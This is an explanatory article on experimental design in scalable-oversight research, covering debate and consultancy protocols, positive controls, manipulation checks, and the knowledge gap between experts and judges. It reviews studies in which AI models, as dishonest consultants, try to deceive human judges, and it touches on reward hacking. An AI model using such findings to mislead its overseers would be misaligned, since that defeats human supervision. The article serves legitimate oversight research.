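# Positive controls and manipulation checks in oversight protocol experiments

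## Why a null result in an oversight experiment is hard to read

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. Developers train AI systems partly on judgments of which answers are good, and those judgments lose their value when the judge cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that sounds right. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for getting sound verdicts anyway, in which a weaker judge, human or machine, evaluates answers from a stronger or better-informed expert whom the judge has no particular reason to trust. Some experiments that test these protocols find no benefit. Adding positive controls and manipulation checks to an experiment helps readers tell whether such a result counts against the protocol or only against the way the researchers tested it.

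Much of this research concerns debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Two systems argue before a human judge, and each tries to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare every possible destination. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, for a given set of judges and questions, is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues wrote.

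Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported a null result, while *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear gain. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than its comparison condition in 11 of 16 tests on coding and reasoning. Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported significant gains for three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, and none for the other two. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but most of the model judges showed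 no comparable gain.

A null result is one that shows no detectable benefit over the comparison condition. It could mean that debate doesn't help, or that debate would have helped but something in the experiment kept the benefit from showing up in the score.

### The standard experiment

Oversight matters most where nobody can check the answer, but an experimenter needs a known answer to score the judge. The usual solution is a design called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues put it into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than ordinary people and worse than specialists. The ordinary people work with the model, and the specialists only mark the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues used exam and reading questions that already had answers,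 so they needed no specialists. Later debate experiments have mostly done the same.

In a particularly clean debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The judge saw a question and two answers, one of them right, but never saw the story. Two experts who could read the story each defended one answer, in turns of at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be certified verbatim quotation. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. Because the stories were fiction, judges had no useful knowledge of their own, and in 91% of the debates their opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

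Hiding a text from one party is the easy way to make the other an expert. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested questions in mathematics, science and logic where the judge and experts saw the same material, and relied on the judge being a weaker model. That gap in ability is closer to the one people worry about, but it is much harder to guarantee.

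The last ingredient is a comparison condition, and the choices are easier to explain with an example. Suppose a judge who hasn't read a story has to decide whether the engineer in it knew about a leak before her ship sailed. In the story, the engineer quietly ordered two spare pumps the night before, which shows that she knew.

In debate, one expert argues that she knew and quotes the line about the pumps. The other argues that she didn't and quotes the captain praising the hull. The expert with the correct answer can point out that the captain spoke before the inspection. In consultancy, a single expert must defend an answer chosen by coin toss, so the judge hears about the pumps or the captain's praise, but never both. In open consultancy, the single expert reads the story and chooses which answer to argue for. The judge most likely hears about the pumps, but if the expert has misread the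 story, nobody is there to object.

The same debates can yield a success or a null result depending on the baseline they are compared with. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which an expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a system learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Judges in their experiment scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a probably weak baseline because the expert argues for the wrong answer so often. In their results, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but on questions with no hidden text, the same debates showed a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone.

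Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, is a tougher comparison, but judges can be fairly accurate in it while providing very little oversight. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the consultant chose the right answer for 84% of the questions in mathematics, science and logic, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 84%. The judges were about equally persuaded whether the consultant had chosen rightly or wrongly.

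### The chain from expert to score

A protocol can raise the judge's accuracy only if the experts know more than the judge and argue competently, their arguments carry evidence the judge can use, the judge understands the task and uses that evidence, and the score has room to rise. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, remark of study plans in general that a chain of inference is only as strong as its weakest link. This applies closely to oversight experiments, because each step depends on the one before it.

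The assumption that the model knows more than its overseer fails more often than one would expect. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of their two tasks because that person outscored the model when working alone, and so had little to learn from it. The excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading questions, against 57% and 49% for the other participants. Kenton and colleagues had the same problem with their strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters. On questions with no text hidden from the judge, it did worse after a debate than alone, and they sensibly concluded that this result was not informative about oversight.

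Experts who know the answer may still argue badly. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4 in 2023, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. They suggested that the model might not yet argue or deceive at a human level, or that their prompts had not elicited the skill. Poor arguing narrows the gap between the two scores, because a weak honest debater lowers the score in debate and a weak dishonest consultant raises the score in consultancy. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later project at New York University that ended after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not make a competent case for wrong answers to easy questions.

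Competent debaters can also overlook an important point. In the ship example, the honest side might talk at length about the engineer's character and never quote the line about the pumps. Of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, 46% came after the honest side missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

After receiving the evidence, the judge has to use it. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts to see how often judges worked through a claim themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In one of the two pairings with no benefit, that rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. They call these nulls "failures to use the signal, not failures to receive it". That explanation may be too simple, because in both pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so there was little signal worth using.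 The weak signal and the failure to use it occurred together, and five pairings are too few to tell which caused the null results.

How much a judge's accuracy can improve depends on the questions as much as on the judge. Some of Carro and colleagues' model judges started at about 85% before reading any debate, which leaves at most 15 points to gain, and fewer if any of the questions are ambiguous. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training on an AI judge's verdicts, provides some direct evidence that room for improvement matters. It found that extra rounds of debate helped more when the researchers had deliberately weakened the judge.

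After finding which step failed in a debate experiment, researchers still have to decide whether the failure counts against the protocol, as some failures do. If the experts know no more than the judge, the experiment has not tested debate. If strong, well-informed experts argue hard and the decisive evidence still doesn't come out, debate itself seems to have failed, because it is supposed to bring out such evidence. A judge who ignores good evidence is harder to classify, because better instructions might fix the problem, or judges of that kind might just behave that way.

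### How a 20-point benefit becomes 4 points

Suppose judges score 60% alone, and suppose debate lifts them to 80% in every session where the decisive evidence reaches the judge and the judge uses it. In all other sessions it changes nothing. Now let the evidence reach judges in 50% of sessions, and let them use it in 40% of those. The benefit that the experiment measures is

0.50 × 0.40 × 20 points = 4 points.

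Average accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. Neither of the two rates looks disastrous by itself, so nobody notices them without measuring them.

A true difference of 4 percentage points is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% at the customary 5% significance threshold, an experimenter needs roughly 80 independent judgments per condition. Detecting a rise from 60% to 64% takes about 2,300. With 100 judgments per condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points either way, so the experiment would very probably show no significant effect of debate.

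Sessions where the protocol breaks down can cancel its benefit as well as dilute it. Suppose that in the other 80% of sessions the dishonest side's argument goes unanswered, which lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 points on average. The overall loss is 0.80 × 5 = 4 points, which offsets the 4-point gain from the 20% of sessions where debate worked as intended. The net effect is zero, so collecting more judgments would not help. How much a null result should lower confidence in a protocol therefore depends on how likely such breakdowns were beforehand.

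### The checks

Laboratories routinely use positive controls, which are conditions in which an effect should appear if the experiment can detect one at all. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives the example of a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, the protective layer around a colony. Some of the small wells on each plate receive the new compounds, and others receive an antibiotic already known to block biofilm completely. If biofilm grows in the antibiotic wells too, something is wrong with the plate, and the failure of the new compounds is not evidence that they don't work. Other wells receive no compound, and biofilm has to grow in them because otherwise there would be nothing to block.

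A manipulation check measures whether the experimental treatment produced the state it was meant to produce. The term is common in psychology, where the check is typically a verbal question asked at a fixed point in the procedure (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018, *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*). *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments that push people towards quick or slow thinking about moral dilemmas, explains why the check is needed. If the push doesn't change their judgments, the style of thinking may not matter, or the push may have failed to change how anyone thought. Researchers in that field often compare response times to find out. In a debate experiment, the equivalent would be to count the transcripts that contain the decisive passage. Unlike a positive control, which adds a condition with its own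 score, a manipulation check measures something within the existing conditions.

An oracle control is a positive control that gives the honest side or the judge the correct answer, the decisive evidence or the location of the error. In experiments that train models, it can instead supply a reward based on the true answer. It tests only the steps after the point where the help enters. If the judge is given the line about the pumps, the result no longer depends on the experts, so a score that stays at 60% means the problem is in the judge, the task or the scoring. If only the honest debater is given the line, the debater still has to use it to convince the judge. When judges succeed with the line in hand but fail when only the debater has it, this suggests that the information is being lost in the arguing.

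The floor is the judge's accuracy without help, and the ceiling is the accuracy of someone with full knowledge or access on the same questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using model judges and questions about a hidden story. The judges scored 48% from the question alone and 92.5% with the full story. Debate brought them to about 76%, roughly 60% of the way from floor to ceiling. If the floor had been 85% and the ceiling 88%, a null result would have revealed little about whether debate helps, because there would have been so little room for improvement.

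A catch trial is an easy item, mixed in with the real ones, that any attentive judge should get right. It is the easiest check to add, but it tests very little beyond attention and a basic grasp of the task. A judge can pass every catch trial and still not know how to use a technical quotation, such as one about pumps.

| Condition | Check | Sign of a broken link |
|---|---|---|
| The experts know more than the judge | Manipulation check: experts and judge answer the same questions separately | Their scores are about equal |
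| The experts argue competently | Manipulation check: raters grade each side's case | An expert concedes, hedges or barely defends the assigned answer |
| The arguments carry usable evidence | Manipulation check on the transcripts; oracle control on the honest side | The decisive passage seldom appears, or accuracy jumps once the honest side has it |
| The judge understands the task and uses the evidence | Oracle control on the judge; catch trials | The judge errs with the evidence in hand, or misses easy items |
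| The score has room to rise | Floor and ceiling | The two accuracies lie close together |

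## Checking that the experts know more than the judges

Researchers often assume that the expert knows more than the judge because it is a bigger model or has read a text that the judge hasn't. Measuring the gap requires three scores on the same questions, preferably collected before any debates.

### Three scores

The first score is the judge's accuracy when working alone, which is the floor. The judge should work under the same conditions as in the protocol, with the same time limit, answer options and tools. If judges can search the web during a debate, they need to be able to search it when working alone too.

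The second is the expert's accuracy when answering alone. It answers directly, without an assigned side, because a debater told to defend a wrong answer doesn't show which answer it would have picked.

The third is the ceiling. When the experiment hides a text from the judge, the best ceiling is the score of the same kind of judge who can read the text, because that score reflects the judge's misreadings and any ambiguous questions. When nothing is hidden, the ceiling has to come from specialists.

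The room for improvement is the ceiling minus the floor, and the expert's lead is the expert's score minus the floor. The lead is often the tighter limit, because a debater can't pass on evidence it never found.

Suppose judges score 72% alone, the expert scores 80%, the ceiling is 82%, and the plan is to collect 200 judgments per condition. A protocol can then raise accuracy by at most 10 points. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate covered about 60% of the distance from floor to ceiling. If it did equally well here, accuracy would rise by 6 points, from 72% to 78%. The experiment would have only about a 28% chance of detecting that rise, and raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 820 judgments per condition. Even a perfect protocol, which lifted judges to 82%, would go undetected in about one experiment in three.

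If the questions have a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 92%, the same 60% recovery is a gain of 25 points, and about 60 judgments per condition are enough to detect it. Finding better questions usually takes far fewer resources than collecting more judgments.

The floor and ceiling are also estimates. If each is based on 200 independent answers, the 10-point gap in the first example has a margin of error of about 8 points. With 50 answers each, the margin is about 16 points, so a small pilot isn't enough to distinguish a modest gap from no gap.

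### How QuALITY builds in a gap

Several debate experiments with a hidden text, including those by Parrish and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, took their questions from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers for the dataset, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write four-option questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words.

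Two sets of annotators then answered every question. Five people read the question first, then had 40 seconds with the passage and a search function, and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Three to five others read the whole passage with no time limit. A question entered the hard subset if most of the timed annotators got it wrong, while most of the untimed ones agreed on an answer and called the question unambiguous. About half of the 6,737 questions qualified. Writers earned a bonus for each hard question, which encouraged them to write questions that people couldn't answer by skimming.

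The timed annotators scored 48.2% overall. They scored 83.8% on the easy catch question included in each batch of ten, so they were evidently trying. They improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. A floor measured on newcomers can therefore be well below what the same people would score a few weeks later.

Experiments that use the hard subset still need to measure a floor. A question counts as hard if most people couldn't answer it correctly with 45 seconds to look at the passage, which is a different condition from never seeing the passage. The answer options also contain clues. Pang and colleagues trained a model that saw only the questions and options, and it scored 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Only five people tried each question under the time limit, so some questions landed in the hard subset by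 chance, and a new group with the same limit would probably do a little better on it.

Choosing questions with a low floor can also lower the ceiling. Fresh readers with unlimited time scored 97.0% on the easy half and 89.1% on the hard half, and annotators were slightly more likely to call a hard question ambiguous or unanswerable. The hard half still has much more room between floor and ceiling, but some of its difficulty comes from ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which expert knowledge can't fix.

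### Ceilings borrowed from other studies

Bowman and colleagues compared their participants with "expert" accuracies of 90% on exam questions and 93.5% on QuALITY, both taken from earlier publications. The 90% figure is the exam dataset creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would score, not a measurement.

The 93.5% ceiling was measured under different conditions from those the participants faced. Pang and colleagues took the majority vote of three people who had read the passages without a time limit, on 367 questions from 20 passages. Bowman and colleagues' participants had five minutes per question and answered a different sample of 100. Individually, they averaged 76.8% with the model's help, 17 points below the ceiling. When the researchers pooled their answers by a weighted vote, the score was 86.0%, 7.5 points below the ceiling, so more than half of the apparent shortfall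 came from comparing individuals with a majority vote.

The accuracy of single readers would be a better ceiling for individuals. QuALITY's annotators individually agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, but their own votes helped decide that answer, so the figure overstates their accuracy.

The floor in that experiment had a similar weakness. Participants answered one sample of 100 questions with the model and a separate sample without it, so one set may have been easier. Their gains of 18 and 28 points are too large for this to matter much, but it would be a serious problem in an experiment designed to detect a 5-point gain.

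### Varying the strength of the judge

Kenton and colleagues varied the gap between debaters and judges in their 2024 experiment. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the debates, and four models of different strength judged them, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Every judge also answered without a debate, which gave a floor for its accuracy. On the three tasks with a hidden text, the judges answered the same questions again with the text, which gave a ceiling. The other tasks had no hidden text, so the nearest substitute for a ceiling was the debater model's own accuracy, which was only 71% on the one task that included images.

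On text-only tasks, the outcome depended on both the judge and the kind of gap:

| Judge | Debate against judge alone, text hidden | Debate against judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

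The bottom row shows most clearly why the gap needs measuring, because the debaters' only advantage over this judge came from hiding the text. The top row suggests that a gap can also be too wide. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any of the protocols. An average over the four judges would have shown a small effect of debate and hidden these differences.

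With the text hidden, every judge did best when it simply read the text. Debate recovered only part of what the judge was missing.

Hiding a text from the judge doesn't guarantee a knowledge gap either. One of the three hidden-text tasks, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a language model may well know the answers without seeing the articles. The science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues used avoided this problem.

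On tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, the highest achievable accuracy may be well below 100%. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, all about common misconceptions. In 6 of them, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest side had interpreted it to suit its answer.

### When the judges can look things up

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to ensure a large gap in knowledge between experts and judges by choosing obscure subjects: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. Every question had two options, and they selected the questions so that the model answered exactly 75% of them correctly.

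In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. Half of them also read an argument from the model for each of the two possible answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate. Half of each group knew that they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful.

Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, a real gain but significantly below the 75% they would have got by always copying the model's answer. Those who read both arguments ended at 73% and the others at 69%, but neither reading the arguments nor the bonus made a significant difference to how much participants improved. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read both arguments did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most. The researchers hadn't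 planned that comparison, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

Participants in this study had to answer comprehension questions during the instructions, and the researchers replaced anyone who missed more than three or averaged under two minutes per question. They also read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the expert model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model argued for the correct answer, not the one recorded in advance, and didn't clearly contradict itself afterwards. Some items meant to test whether people could catch the model's error therefore contained no error.

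The second study fixed this by showing everyone the same prewritten answer. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. One group also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide them in checking its answer.

The guide didn't help. The group that had it scored 73% and the control group 74% (p = 0.19). The researchers chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the margin of error on the difference was about 2 points, so even a small benefit is unlikely on these questions. In the first of two waves, people with the guide did slightly worse than the control group. The second wave offered $15 for each correct answer, and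 the difference disappeared.

A small side group explains the null result better than the main comparison does. Ten people answered the same questions with web search and no AI help, and they also scored 73%. Before searching or seeing the model's answer, the main participants had given the correct answer only slightly better than even odds. The baseline was therefore near 50% for people relying on memory and about 73% for people with a search engine. The judges had a search engine, so a model scoring 75% had almost no lead over their baseline.

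Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. The margin of error on their average is about 9 points either way, and the researchers added the group outside the randomised comparison. But two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answer. Luck probably contributed to those two scores, but they still suggest that the questions left plenty of room for improvement and that the model wasn't able to provide it. An experimenter who had measured only the room for improvement would have missed the second problem.

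Recchia, Mangat and colleagues write in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, that these null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The floor measurement is a specific reason to agree with them, at least about the second study.

### What an average gap can hide

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people working alone and the model asked directly both averaged 57.2% on the exam questions. The model, which served as the expert, therefore had no lead on average. More elaborate prompting raised its score only to 65.6%, yet people working with the model scored 75.4%.

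Bowman and colleagues noted that participants had developed ways of cross-examining the model, such as asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation to look for contradictions. Recchia and colleagues later found in the transcripts that longer conversations tended to end in worse answers. Participants averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they didn't consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

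Some arithmetic shows how far that could go. Suppose people know some answers for certain and guess among the four options on the others. To average 57%, they need to know about 43% of the answers. Now let them hand the remaining 57% of the questions to the model, and suppose it gets 57% of those right:

43% + 0.57 × 57% ≈ 76%.

That is almost exactly the observed score, and nobody in this calculation has evaluated an argument.

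The calculation shows only that deferring could be enough to explain the gain. Its assumptions may be wrong, since a model may well do worse on the questions that people don't know. The transcripts don't show whether participants deferred, because people talk longer about hard questions whatever strategy they are using. Deferring also doesn't fit the results from the QuALITY half of the experiment, where accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. Nobody had time to read the stories in full, so few people could have known the answers, and the length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy. Participants described asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the text, which looks much more like oversight.

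It is sensible for a person with an imperfect assistant to defer to it on what they don't know. But this will work as a method of oversight only for a short time, because the judge has nothing to add once the model has all of the judge's knowledge.

An experimenter can see whether this is going on by comparing the expert and the judge question by question instead of on average. Take 100 invented questions, and count the judges as right when most of several unaided judges answer correctly:

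| | Judges right | Judges wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 45 | 30 |
| Expert wrong | 10 | 15 |

On a set of 100 questions, the expert scores 75% and the judges score 55%. The expert's 20-point lead is the difference between 30 questions that only the expert gets right and 10 that only the judges get right. A judge who always copies the expert scores 75%. A judge who also recognises those 10 questions and keeps their own answers scores 85% without learning anything from the arguments. If judges average 80% under a protocol, that average therefore doesn't show whether the arguments helped them.

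On the 30 questions in the top right of the table, the expert has something to teach the judge. OpenAI researchers looked for questions like these in 2019, ones that debaters reliably answer and judges miss. Reporting the protocol's accuracy separately for each cell makes the result much easier to interpret. Each question needs several judges, because a single judge who knows nothing will still get half of all two-option questions right by guessing, and those guesses would look like knowledge.

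### Different kinds of gap

A judge who hasn't read the story about the ship lacks a piece of information, which one quotation about the spare pumps would supply. If the dispute is instead about whether the hull could bear the load, and the judge has all the engineer's calculations but can't follow them, a quotation won't help. The expert has to break the calculation into steps small enough for the judge to check.

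Experiments with a hidden text mostly test the first situation. Kenton and colleagues point to a result from Khan and colleagues that suggests judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. If so, much of the benefit on such tasks comes from delivering evidence, and success on them is weak support for using debate to supervise a system that reasons better than its judge. To compare the two kinds of gap on the same questions, Kenton and colleagues ran a set of very hard science questions twice, once with everyone seeing only the question and once with the debaters also given a specialist's written explanation.

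Skill is harder to pass on. The same researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to use it.

An expert can also be better at solving problems without being better at spotting errors, the skill many protocols require. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve from scratch. A check in their own second study points the same way. GPT-4 answered three quarters of the questions correctly. For the 12 it got wrong, specialists reviewed its suggestions for checking its answer and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Even among the suggestions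 GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%.

If the protocol depends on criticism, the expert and the judge should each take a second test. The experimenter shows both a set of proposed solutions, half of them wrong, and asks which are wrong and where the error is. An expert who solves far more problems than the judge but does no better on this test may have little to offer as a critic. In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a lead in solving problems did not predict which judges benefited.

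## Checking that the experts argue as well as their role requires

An expert can know the right answer and see the flaw in the wrong one but still argue badly. To argue well, the honest debater has to show the judge the decisive evidence. The dishonest debater has to make the wrong answer believable, because an experiment can't show that a protocol protects judges from deception if nobody seriously tries to deceive them.

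Researchers have used four measures of how well experts do these jobs: whether an expert defends its assigned answer at all, how good its arguments and evidence are, how often it deceives the judge when its answer is wrong, and how often it beats other debaters.

### Defending the assigned answer

Developers train chat models to be honest, so a model told to defend a false answer may refuse, hedge or concede partway through. Concessions raise the judge's accuracy even when the protocol doesn't help the judge. Khan and colleagues point out that if the dishonest debater conceded every time, accuracy would be 100%, yet the protocol would be useless on questions where the model didn't know the answer.

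The researchers found that concessions were easy to cause by accident. Rewording a small part of one consultant prompt caused concessions on another 3% of the questions. Giving the dishonest side its own prompt with tips on deception raised accuracy, usually because the debater had admitted that its answer was wrong. The researchers settled on using the same prompt for both sides and adding a message in which the model restates its assigned answer before it argues. Debaters also conceded often on general-knowledge exam questions, where it is hard to build a convincing case for a wrong answer, and no rewording of the prompt fixed this.

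*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests how much a concession matters. In that study, language models and people tried to persuade participants of answers that were sometimes false. When the participant and the model disagreed, the model succeeded 71% of the time if it didn't concede and 8% of the time if it did.

Suppose dishonest consultants concede in one session out of ten, and take those two success rates at face value. The consultants then fool the judge in

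0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 8% ≈ 65% of dishonest sessions,

instead of 71%. Half of all consultancy sessions are dishonest, so the overall consultancy score rises by about 3 points, and debate has to do 3 points better to show the same advantage. The real effect is probably smaller, because models are likelier to concede where their case was weak to begin with.

One question in the study required the model to argue that a sourdough starter which doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size on day 5, when the right answer is day 9. Models arguing for day 5 conceded 54% of the time, and this question produced 48% of all the models' concessions. In conversations where the persuader had a false answer to defend, the concession rate also rose during the session, from 1.9% on a participant's first trial to 13.3% on the fifth. It is better to report the rate by question, by side and by position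 in the session, because an overall rate hides both patterns.

Counting concessions isn't enough, because an expert can fail to argue for its answer without openly conceding. In the same study, human persuaders did not advocate their assigned position at any point in 9.1% of their conversations, and model persuaders did not in 3.5% of theirs. A label for concessions caught only about a third of these cases. Human debaters evidently need this check at least as much as models do.

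In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues worried about a subtler failure, in which two debaters trained to be truthful drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. They instructed each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, to keep its arguments consistent with a broader stance on the topic. This is a sensible precaution, but checking whether it worked still requires reading a sample of the transcripts and counting how many contain two distinct positions. The researchers chose the debater partly for its lead over the judges on benchmark leaderboards, but those don't show whether a model will hold a false position for three rounds.

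### Rating the arguments

An expert can also stick to its answer but argue for it poorly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people grade the arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, an experiment that found no benefit from debate. Their earlier study had given judges a single argument for each answer. Since debate normally involves replies, they added a round of counter-arguments to test whether this was what the earlier setup lacked.

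They recruited writers through a freelancing site and tested 14 candidates by having each write 15 counter-arguments about one story. Two graders scored every submission on how convincing the counter-arguments were, how useful the quotations were, and whether the writer had addressed the opposing argument. The best candidates got the job and earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had argued for. The bonus was $0.20 if that answer was correct and $0.75 if it was incorrect, because arguing against the truth is harder.

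The 16 judges were the better-performing half of 32 pilot participants. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the story. They also saw quotations that the writers had picked out, and in one of the two conditions they saw the arguments as well. Judges could abstain, and the researchers varied the payments so that abstaining made sense below either 60% or 75% confidence.

The arguments made no significant difference to how many questions judges answered correctly. With the lower threshold for abstaining, judges answered 74.8% correctly without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds. With the higher threshold, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%.

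One possible explanation was that the second round contained no real replies. Writers earned their bonuses when judges picked their side, so they might simply have written a better opening argument and ignored the one they were supposed to answer. To find out, the researchers drew four stories at random and had two people rate every argument about each. They found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect answers, clearly responded to the opposing argument. They also rated quality on a scale from 1 to 10:

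| | For the correct answer | For the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-argument | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The check on responsiveness is convincing. It uses a simple yes-or-no question about exactly what the study had added, and the answer is clear. This makes it very unlikely that the null result came from writers failing to respond to each other's arguments.

The quality ratings are weaker evidence, chiefly because four of the researchers did the rating. They had read the stories, and they had an interest in showing that the arguments had given debate a fair chance. They defined quality by whether the rater could think of a more convincing argument, which depends on the rater's imagination as well as the writer's skill. Two raters of the same argument differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average. The raters also weren't given any deliberately bad arguments, so a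 reader can't tell whether a poor argument would have scored 3 or 6.

Outside raters who don't know the results would fix much of this, especially if the experimenter includes some arguments with the key evidence removed. If those arguments also average 7, the scale isn't measuring what the experimenter needs. Asking raters a narrower question also helps, such as whether the argument contains the passage that settles the matter.

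Even good arguments would not have helped if the judges didn't need them. In a later comparison of the two designs, Michael and colleagues suggested that Parrish and colleagues' judges may have learned enough from skimming the story to pay little attention to the arguments. They also noted that the writers had less reason to avoid weak claims because they never had to defend them against further questioning. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence that one exchange of written arguments adds little to a set of quotations and a few minutes with the text, but much weaker evidence about longer debates before a judge who can't see the text.

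### Why GPT-4's debates showed no benefit

Michael and colleagues ran that second kind of debate in 2023, using questions from the same dataset. They recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the rest were members of the research team. Partway through, the researchers added sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, while humans still judged.

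| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| New quotation per round, in characters (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotations | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |

Debate had a significant 10-point advantage with human experts (p = 0.04), which disappeared with GPT-4. Accuracy data alone could not have explained why, but the researchers had also measured how the experts argued.

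The quotations are the clearest sign of a problem with GPT-4's debating. Judges couldn't see the story, so quotations were their only solid evidence, and GPT-4's debates supplied about a third as much new quotation per round as the human debates. More than a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates was repetition, even though the prompt had told it several times not to repeat a quotation and had included two sample transcripts from human sessions. Judges complained that it was hard to get anything new from the model.

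Judges also rated the debaters on scales from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 for how well it answered its opponent's arguments and 2.2 for the quality of its evidence, while humans averaged 2.5 on both. Judges filled in the form after learning the correct answer, so a judge who had just been wrong may have marked the debaters down. The quotation counts don't have this weakness, and they also suggest that GPT-4 argued less well than the humans.

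In the consultancies, GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges than humans were, fooling them 13% of the time when dishonest, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges took clumsy lies as a strong clue but never fully trusted an honest consultant. Judges had also shared ways to expose the model, such as asking it to summarise the whole story or discuss the other answer, which often revealed that it was lying.

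These percentages come from small numbers of sessions. If about half of the 76 GPT-4 consultancies were dishonest, the 13-point gap between 87% and 74% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so judges may not have been more accurate against a dishonest model than an honest one. The gap between GPT-4's 13% success at deception and the humans' 40% is too large to attribute to chance. It also matters more, because consultancy was meant to represent the worst case, a consultant who deceives the judge. GPT-4 rarely managed this, so debate had little deception to protect judges from.

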